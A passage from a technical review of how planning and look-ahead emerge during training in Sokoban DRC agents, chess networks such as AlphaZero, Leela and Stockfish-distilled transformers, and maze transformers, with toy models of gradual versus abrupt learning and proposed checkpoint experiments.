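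However, an agent benefits from the careful first push only if it can follow it up. Suppose it sets out on the careful route and finishes with probability $q$, and that a failed attempt places no boxes and returns −3.2. The careful route is better than the greedy push when

$$6.3\,q - 3.2\,(1 - q) > -2.2,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 11%. In the crude model used earlier, an agent that gets each move right 80% of the time solves this level only 2% of the time. Training would therefore favour the greedy push at first. On a level that takes five moves, the same agent would succeed 33% of the time.

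A partly formed plan can already increase reward on short levels. A network that can extend a route by only two squares will choose better pushes when a box is close to its target. The DRC applies the same filters at every square, so the connections it strengthens on easy levels are also available for longer routes elsewhere. As the agent finishes more levels, careful opening moves start to lead to reward on longer ones. Easy levels partly fill the role that shallow searches have in AlphaZero, because they make a little look-ahead useful before the network can look far ahead.

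Reward is much less informative than a search target because it reflects only the outcomes of moves the agent actually made. To learn from reward, an agent that plays the knight sacrifice 10% of the time would have to try it and then find the rook move too, whereas a search can discover both moves without playing either.

### Learning from a fixed teacher

Supervised networks fall between these two cases, because they learn from a planner's results but don't improve the planner. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce.

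They converted Stockfish's scores, which are in hundredths of a pawn, into winning chances:

$$\text{win \%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,x}} .$$

An advantage of one pawn ($x = 100$) becomes a winning chance of about 59%. The network takes a position and a move, then predicts which of 128 equal ranges the winning chance falls into.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict either the value of a position or Stockfish's best move. Among small networks, those that predicted the value of each move solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for those that predicted the value of a position and 65.7% for those that predicted the best move. Labelling every legal move produces far more training data, and a test with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the extra data explains the advantage.

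The choice of training target also affects what foresight is useful for. Every forced checkmate has the same label, 100%, whether it takes three moves or five. Training therefore doesn't favor the faster one, and the network sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that uses Stockfish to choose the move in such positions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained maze transformers on an even more explicit target, the full route. But most steps require only finding the next open square, so looking ahead improves the network's predictions mainly at forks.

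| Networks | What the network learns from | What looks ahead to produce it | Does a better network improve the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and Leela | The search's move distribution and the game's result | MCTS guided by the network | Yes |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformers | Stockfish's evaluations | Stockfish | No |
| Maze transformers | Solved routes | A maze solver | No |
| DRC | Rewards for its own moves | Nothing outside the network | There is no teacher |

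### Why the effect on timing is unknown

Agents can learn look-ahead without search targets. Interventions on Leela and the DRC show that both use information about later moves, and the DRC learned to do so from reward alone. Even without search targets, the DRC rivals MuZero in Sokoban according to Taufeeque and colleagues, and outperforms it according to Bush and colleagues.

Search targets might still make look-ahead appear earlier, since they include good moves that the agent hasn't tried. They might also delay it, because an agent that searches before every move can play well while its network still relies on simple patterns. No published study appears to have tested either effect while holding the architecture, game and data fixed. AlphaZero's timeline can't be meaningfully compared with the DRC's, because the networks, games and units of training all differ.

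Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained MuZero and a DRC on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. They then trained other networks to predict each agent's next five moves. Giving these networks the line of moves that MuZero's search visited most raised their accuracy from 40% to 87%, while giving them the DRC's memory helped only moderately. MuZero's search produces its plan as a list of moves, which is much easier to use than a plan stored in activations, so the result doesn't show that MuZero's network had more foresight. The architectures also differ, and Chung and colleagues tested each agent at only one stage of training.

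A fairer experiment would train two copies of DRC(3,3) on the same Boxoban levels, one to maximize reward and the other to match search results, and compare their planning effects and probe scores at each checkpoint. Both copies should choose their training moves without search, as in the version of MuZero that used search only for its targets. Otherwise, the second copy would also see better positions. Their training data would be identical only if both learned from the same recorded games.

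Look-ahead could also appear earlier when training is measured in environment steps than when it is measured in total computation. Hamrick and colleagues used 25 simulations per move in Sokoban, so a million environment steps would also include about 25 million simulated ones.

### Whether distilled networks only memorise

One objection to the evidence from chess is that a network trained on search results may only store them. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used were in the training data, so memorising individual positions can't explain much of their networks' performance. But a network could store general patterns that would work on many new boards.

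*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a more demanding test. The researchers trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing every position in which a player had extra promoted pieces or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested it on unfamiliar kinds of position:

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move |
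|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The small drop on unfamiliar puzzles is good evidence against simple memorisation. The failure on boards full of knights suggests that the network isn't running a general search, since such a search would work with any number of knights. The lower scores are partly due to the measure, because a position with many good moves gives the network more ways to differ from Stockfish's top move. In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

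These tests score only the chosen move, so they can't distinguish look-ahead from patterns that generalise well. The interventions on Leela are more informative, because a network that only retrieved stored answers would not need information at the square where a later move lands. Lin and colleagues describe a defensive example in BT4 where the opponent's queen and rook threaten checkmate on h7. The network moves a knight to a square from which it can defend h7, and information about that defence passes from h7 back to the square where the knight will land.

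The puzzles that Leela gets wrong are also evidence against memorization. Sandmann and colleagues think that these positions most likely never occurred in training. Even so, in 97% of them, Leela's value output is higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it plays. The network has therefore learned something that applies to these new positions, although its policy doesn't make full use of it. A one-move search would often be enough to start correcting the policy.

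The DRC had no search results to memorise. It solves nearly all the unfiltered test levels, and editing its stored routes changes where it pushes the boxes, which suggests that it doesn't rely only on habits it could have stored from its own successful attempts.

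## Whether planning appears gradually or abruptly

The DRC started with random weights and had no examples to imitate, but by the end of training it was building and revising routes. Several studies recorded parts of this change or of similar changes in other networks.

### The dates side by side

| Network | Change | When | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC trained for 2 billion environment steps | Average weights take the signs needed for competition between directions | 10 to 19 million | 0.5% to 0.95% |
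| Same run | Most of the planning effect appears | By 70 million | 3.5% |
| Same run | The planning effect stops growing | About 200 million | 10% |
| Same run | The effect slowly shrinks on medium levels | 200 million to 2 billion | 10% to 100% |
| DRC trained for 250 million environment steps | Probe scores and the benefit of thinking time rise | Within the first 50 million | Within the first 20% |
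| AlphaZero, trained for 1 million updates | Many chess concepts start to become readable | About 32,000 | 3.2% |
| Same run | Probe accuracy for Stockfish's total score levels off | About 128,000 | 12.8% |

The first four rows describe a single run, so they reliably show the order of events. The weights that Taufeeque and colleagues tracked had the right signs by 19 million steps, when the benefit of thinking time was still rising steeply.

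Bush and colleagues' agent is the closest comparison. It is also a DRC(3,3) and learned from the same unfiltered levels, although its rewards and view of the board differ. The last column makes the two agents look less alike than they are, because 50 million steps is 20% of one run and 2.5% of the other. The number of steps is the better scale because, early in training, a run's planned length affects the network only through the learning-rate schedule. The 50 million figure marks the end of Bush and colleagues' closely spaced checkpoints, not when planning emerged.

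AlphaZero's dates aren't comparable with either. The DRC's competition weights have the right signs after about 3,700 weight updates, and most of its planning effect is present after about 13,700, compared with 32,000 for AlphaZero's concepts. But the two systems differ in network, game and training signal, and the concepts aren't plans. The similarity between the percentages of training (3.2% and 3.5%) is meaningless because McGrath and colleagues call their million steps an arbitrary training time.

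The evidence for mazes is correlational. In one of Ivanitskiy and colleagues' transformers, the accuracy of decoding a map of the maze from the network's activations rose fastest while performance was improving most sharply. Nobody has identified when in training a plan first appears in a maze network.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

The crude model used earlier, in which an agent must get every step right and errors are independent, can also show how the benefit of thinking changes. Suppose extra thinking time always prevents a fifth of the errors.

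| Each step right | 5-step levels solved | 20-step levels solved | 20-step levels solved with thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 19% | 7 points |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 44% | 8 points |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 85% | 3 points |

The agent solves almost no 20-step levels until it gets each step right about 85% of the time, and then its solve rate climbs quickly. On 5-step levels, it improves fairly steadily. Real errors in Sokoban aren't independent, and the agent can undo some of them, so the table shows the shape of the curves but not their exact values.

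Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Some abilities, such as arithmetic, had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Many of these jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with ones that gave partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, finding that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores.

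In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It memorised its training examples first, and its accuracy on new examples jumped much later. After working out the algorithm it used for new examples, they measured how much of that algorithm each checkpoint contained and found that it had been forming gradually long before the jump.

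In Sokoban, probe scores and average weights are the natural measures of hidden progress. Probe scores rise early in training, but the average weights stay near zero for 10 million steps and then move apart, which is harder to reconcile with steady progress. An all-or-nothing score can't explain this delay, because an average weight can take any value, but opposing changes in individual weights may cancel out in the average.

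Continuous measures don't show exactly when an ability begins, either. McGrath and colleagues point out that no probe score between 0 and 1 marks the point where a network starts to represent a concept. They find a sharp jump to a high score more convincing than a slow rise, but describe this as an intuition.

### Slow starts when an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning can also produce a genuine acceleration, because an agent learns only from moves it makes. Let $p$ be the probability that it uses the better of two strategies and $\Delta$ that strategy's advantage in expected return. Suppose a single score $\theta$ sets the probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Raising $\theta$ increases the expected return at a rate of $\Delta p(1-p)$, so gradient training changes $\theta$ at that rate. The probability $p$ changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as $\theta$, which gives

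$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Growth is about 640 times as fast at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.01$. If a teacher supplied the right answer every time, the rate would be $p(1-p)^2$ and the ratio only about 13. Without a teacher, the rate has an extra factor of $p$ because the agent can learn from the better strategy only when it tries it.

| How the agent learns | Time from $p$ = 1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
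|---|---|---|
| From reward for its own moves | 95 | 27 |
| From the right answer | 2.5 | 13 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For an agent that learns from reward, going from 1% to 10% takes 78% of the time needed to go from 1% to 90%. With a teacher, that share is 16%.

The figure of 640 probably overstates the effect in practice, because common optimisers such as Adam enlarge the updates when gradients are small. If $\theta$ rose at a constant rate, $p$ would still grow about 25 times as fast at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.01$.

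*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes a related pattern in language models. It derives an equation in which an attempt's probability changes in proportion to its current value. Another factor in the equation depends on the probabilities of other attempts, so a successful approach can gain from similar ones.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed that learning one skill can delay another. In their simplest example, an agent faces two situations that call for opposite actions, and one of its weights affects both. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are its chances of acting correctly in each, and $u_k$ stands for $J_k(1-J_k)$, then

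$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = u_2\,(2u_2 - u_1).$$

With $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, the rate is −0.006, so the second skill gets worse while the agent learns the first. Once $J_1$ reaches 0.99, the rate becomes +0.015 and the second skill starts to improve. In larger versions with eight situations, the agent went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. In the simple example, the plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained the agent on correct answers instead.

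Greedy pushing and planning might compete in this way, since both use the same weights to choose moves. They might also help each other, if a connection used to find short routes also helps extend longer ones. Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine similarity between the gradients for two parts of a task. Researchers could calculate this similarity between easy and hard Sokoban levels at each checkpoint. A negative similarity early in training would suggest that greedy pushing delays planning.

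Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a different reason to expect jumps. They study an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret $G$ (how far its return falls short of the best possible) against its complexity $\lambda$. After $n$ episodes, leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

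$$nG + \lambda\log n .$$

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so the learner eventually switches from a simple policy to a complex one with less regret. If the policies' complexities differ by 5, the switch comes after about 280 episodes when the complex policy's regret is lower by 0.1, and after about 4,200 when it is lower by only 0.01. Planning in Sokoban helps mainly in a minority of levels, so the theory would predict a late switch to it.

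Elliott and colleagues trained a network to reach cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It later headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply between these stages, and estimated complexity rose at the same points. The researchers tracked the agent's policy but did not test whether the agent represented a route.

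Other evidence suggests smooth change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms. A single dominant component of the weight change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew roughly linearly, so later checkpoints could be predicted from earlier ones. However, those models had already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning began, whereas the DRC's circuit had to develop from random weights.

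### Axes, checkpoints and single runs

How abrupt a change looks depends partly on how researchers plot it. The transition from 10 to 19 million steps is less than half a millimetre wide on a 10-centimetre linear axis that covers all 2 billion steps, but about 8 millimetres wide on a logarithmic axis of the same length that starts at 1 million steps.

A better measure is the time a quantity takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, divided by the time it takes to reach 50%. This ratio doesn't depend on the axis or on how long training continues after the quantity levels off. It is about 0.25 for the growth law above, starting at $p = 0.01$, and about 3.2 for a quantity that follows $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, which rises fastest at the start. Nobody has published this ratio for the planning effect or the probe scores. The time between checkpoints also needs to be much shorter than the transition,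 or the ratio will mostly reflect the checkpoint spacing.

A single run is weak evidence of when a change happens. Under the same growth law, an agent that starts at $p = 0.02$ instead of 0.01 reaches 0.5 in about half the time, so small differences in random starting weights could shift the date considerably. Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The DRC's dates for competition and for the planning effect both come from one run, so their order is more likely than their dates to hold in other runs.

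A smooth rise in the average solve rate can also hide abrupt changes on individual levels. If the longest route a network can plan grows steadily, the network may go from failing a particular level to solving it within a few updates. Levels need routes of different lengths, so these changes happen at different times and the average rises smoothly. Researchers could check for this by recording when each level changes from failed to solved.

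### Building a planner from useful parts

Some parts of the DRC's circuit could be useful before the rest exists. For example, the filters that start routes could be enough to choose the right push when a box is next to its target. At that stage, the network would have only a heuristic.

A connection that extends a route by one square would let the network handle slightly larger gaps. Training on short levels would strengthen this connection, and the network could then reuse it for longer routes.

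These routes would lengthen at an increasing rate even if the weights grew steadily. In the fading model used earlier, a route reaches 3 squares if each square keeps 50% of the previous one's activation, 10 if it keeps 80%, and 21 if it keeps 90%. Going from 50% to 80% adds 7 squares, and going from 80% to 90% adds 11.

Backtracking may need little further learning, since the same connections can erase a failed route once the network produces negative activation at walls.

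Training might also strengthen parts of a planning mechanism before they are useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits through reinforcement learning using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average level changes under selection. In its simplest experiment, a policy chose from a fixed set of actions, each with or without a given trait. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. Training could similarly strengthen an early representation of routes because it occurs alongside good moves, before it influences any of them. Nobody has tested this in a DRC.

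### Parts that may only work together

Being able to extend routes could also make an agent worse. In the small corridor level, the near box is one square from a target, so a network that can only extend routes will complete the greedy route first. It would then push the near box with more confidence and block the corridor. To avoid this, it needs a way to detect that the push conflicts with the route to the far box.

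Whether route extension pays off by itself depends on how common such conflicts are. Suppose it adds $g$ points of return on levels without conflicts and loses $h$ points on the others, which make up a share $c$ of the training levels. Training strengthens the connection only if

$$(1-c)\,g > c\,h .$$

If a harmful route loses twice as much as a helpful one gains, the gains outweigh the losses only when conflicts occur in fewer than a third of levels. Nobody has measured these quantities, so this objection remains unresolved.

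Hubinger and colleagues suspected that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of search: a way to represent states, a model of how actions change them, a heuristic for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan. Having only one of these may do little to improve a network's performance.

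A circuit whose parts depend on one another can improve performance suddenly, even if nothing stops training from strengthening the parts gradually. As a crude model, suppose $m$ parts all have strength $a$, and the benefit is their product, $a^m$. Gradient training then strengthens each part at a rate proportional to $a^{m-1}$. With two parts, growing from 1% to 10% of full strength takes as long as growing from 10% to 100%. With three parts, the first stage takes ten times as long as the second, and with four parts, a hundred times as long. A circuit with many interdependent parts would therefore seem to do nothing for most of its development.

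In the fully trained DRC, removing competition between routes or reversing the negative activation at walls disrupts the plan, so its parts depend on one another. But these parts developed together over 2 billion steps. Earlier in training, a network might work without this competition because its other connections do not yet depend on it.

The other four DRCs that Taufeeque and colleagues examined are some evidence against a strict threshold, because not all of them have negative connections between directions. If the ones without these connections plan as well as the first DRC, a mild preference for the stronger route is enough for planning, and that preference could develop gradually.

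### Predictions for the checkpoints

| Test | If parts help one at a time | If parts only work together | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest route the network can build | Grows by a few squares at a time | Stays very short, then grows quickly | Not measured during training |
| Levels with one good route and levels with conflicting routes | The first kind improves earlier | Both improve at about the same time | Not compared |
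| Connections for extension and competition | Extension strengthens first | Both strengthen together | No separate date for extension |
| Removing competition at an early checkpoint | Hurts mainly on levels with conflicts | Removes most of the benefit of planning | Tested only in the finished network |
| Benefit of thinking time | Begins before competition forms | Begins once competition forms | Rises steeply up to 70 million steps, but its starting point is unclear |

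The last row comes closest to testing whether competition was the only missing part. If it was, most of the planning effect should have appeared soon after 19 million steps. That may have happened, since the published step count for most of the effect is an upper limit. But the effect kept growing until 200 million steps, which suggests that other improvements, or stronger competition weights, also mattered.

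The most useful new experiment would vary route length and conflict separately, using pairs of levels that need equally long routes but include a tempting, harmful push in only one level of each pair. If the parts help one at a time, early checkpoints should first solve short levels without the harmful push, then longer ones. If competition is essential, success on both versions should depend on when that competition forms.

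### The later decline on medium levels

The planning effect on medium levels shrinks gradually over the last 90% of training, starting at about 200 million steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network develops better heuristics for when to think. This is a weaker claim than that heuristics replace planning, because an agent that delays only on levels where it needs more time still plans on those levels.

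The gain from thinking can also shrink simply because the agent fails fewer levels. In the table of 20-step levels, the gain rises from 2 points to 8 and then falls to 3, although thinking prevents the same share of errors throughout.

The weights also show no evidence that training removed the circuit. Both averages kept their signs and continued to grow in magnitude after 19 million steps, and the planning effect on hard levels held steady. The agent may have started using heuristics more often on medium levels, but it seems to have kept the ability to plan.
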